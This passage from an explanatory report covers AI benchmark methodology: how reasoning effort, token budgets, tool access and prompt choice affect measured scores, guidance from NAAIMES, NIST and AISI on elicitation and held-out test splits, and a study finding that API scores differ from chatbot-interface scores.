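According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to underestimate these models by forgetting to ask for steps, but can still do so by setting reasoning effort low, allowing few tokens or not providing tools.

Reasoning effort sets how much reasoning a model does before it answers. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the UK and the US. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to report this setting with every score. It warns that higher effort generally improves results but costs more, and that the effect is especially large in fields such as advanced mathematics.

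Some models vary how long they think before answering. In informal trials for *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes answered a counting task quickly, and usually got it wrong when they did. ChatGPT-5 got it right after thinking for about 400 seconds. The guide recommends telling models to "think hard", a descendant of the 2022 phrase, but a few trials are weak evidence that the wording makes the difference.

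Tools can matter more than the wording or length of the reasoning. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* provides one example by comparing written steps with a program run by a computer. A test that withholds a calculator measures what the model can work out alone, which may suit a mathematics exam but gives a poor estimate of what an engineer could do with the same model.

The best evidence on token budgets comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models as agents that use tools, check the results and decide what to do next, often over many steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

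A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it distorts comparisons between models as well as individual scores. AISI measured task length by how long a skilled human would need, and estimated the longest tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. For the best models on a set of cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

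Using more tokens does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the amount of reasoning significantly affected accuracy in only one of eight tests on two benchmarks of short questions, by 2.2 points.

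A small token budget in 2026 is the same kind of limit as HELM's one-token replies in 2022, but removing it is much more expensive. When a full run means hundreds of tasks with 50 million tokens each, stopping earlier may be sensible, but it is a mistake to present the result as the model's limit.

### Testing for cheap gains before release

Developers cannot try every prompt and setting before they release a model, but they can search systematically for changes that take few resources and might raise scores a lot. Guidance on how to do this is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until March 31, 2026. The international network's document, published in July, builds on that draft and gives more detail on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do.

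A good start is a small set of prompts, fixed before testing and used for every model, such as the question alone, a request for only the answer, a request for reasoning, and a few worked examples. Publishing all four scores avoids the inflation that comes from choosing the best prompt after seeing the results. Aali and colleagues likewise recommend that public rankings report results from several prompts. Ariel and colleagues add that evaluators should say how they obtained direct answers and how often the replies ran long.

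This also keeps the main advantage of a single template, since every model still faces the same conditions. NAAIMES distinguishes between producing answers and grading them. Grading should always follow the same rules. Prompts and settings should also be the same when the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, but they may differ when it is to find out what each model can do.

An evaluator who wants to search further, for example by rewriting instructions for one model, needs separate questions for the search and the final score:

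> chosen prompt = the prompt with the highest accuracy on the tuning questions
>
> reported score = the chosen prompt's accuracy on questions that played no part in the choice

NAAIMES suggests that the evaluator use 2 to 5 questions for free experiments, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the final set until tuning is over.

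On small benchmarks, this split leaves few questions for the final measurement. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would have perhaps 250 in its final set, and a score of 65% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the average gain from reasoning in the HELM re-run. Comparing prompts question by question narrows the margin, but using fewer tuning questions may be better. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share. Aali and colleagues needed no more than 100 questions to choose between prompts, took them from the benchmarks' training data and kept the full test sets for the final scores.

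For token budgets and reasoning effort, a curve is more informative than one score. The evaluator runs the same tasks at several budgets and plots accuracy against tokens. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably add little. To save money, AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs and to find the smallest informative budget.

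Finally, evaluators should report how much effort they put into eliciting the model's best performance. NAAIMES advises recording every setting tested, including those that did not help, and the reasons for the final choice. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly tells its researchers to begin with a baseline and a pilot study, share negative results, and try every prompting technique that might help, "including chain-of-thought reasoning".

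However, a checklist can only include known techniques. AISI's list includes chain of thought, but no list from early 2020 would have. The free experiments and the advice to read transcripts of failed runs are therefore more important than they look. Hobbyists discovered written steps through that kind of experimenting, and setting aside a few questions for it takes little effort.

The guidance is voluntary, and NAAIMES acknowledges that nobody has settled which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. For question-answering tests, the evidence suggests starting with the request for reasoning, which produced nearly all of the average gain in the HELM re-run with a small fraction of the prompt length. For agents, a few runs with a much larger budget are probably more useful than rewording the prompt again.

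### Scores from the API and answers in the chatbot

Even a carefully measured benchmark score may not apply to the product most people use. Evaluators usually test a model through its API, which lets software send prompts to it directly. On a chatbot's website, the company also adds hidden instructions and perhaps other processing that outsiders cannot see.

Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface, five times each. They turned off chat history and memory, used a fresh browser session for every question, and graded all the answers the same way. Accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks was 3.4 points higher through the API, and all seven systems scored higher that way. That difference is not much smaller than the 4.8 points that asking for reasoning added in the HELM re-run.

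The gap between the two routes varied widely. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test of working out what a word refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website. For other combinations of system and benchmark, scores were higher on the website. The systems' rankings on the two routes matched only partly, with an average correlation of 0.52. The match was poor on MMLU, where the systems scored within a few points of each other, and nearly perfect on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

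Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. Adding approximate copies of the companies' hidden instructions made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the website, but reduced the average size of the accuracy gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not remove the gap either. These averages exceed 3.4 points because they ignore the direction of each gap and cover only some of the systems.

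The comparison cannot show what causes the gap. Companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers on their websites, so some of the difference could come from the model itself. Either way, evaluators have to test a chatbot directly to make claims about it. This is slower than using an API, and some companies' terms of service may forbid the automated browsing it requires.
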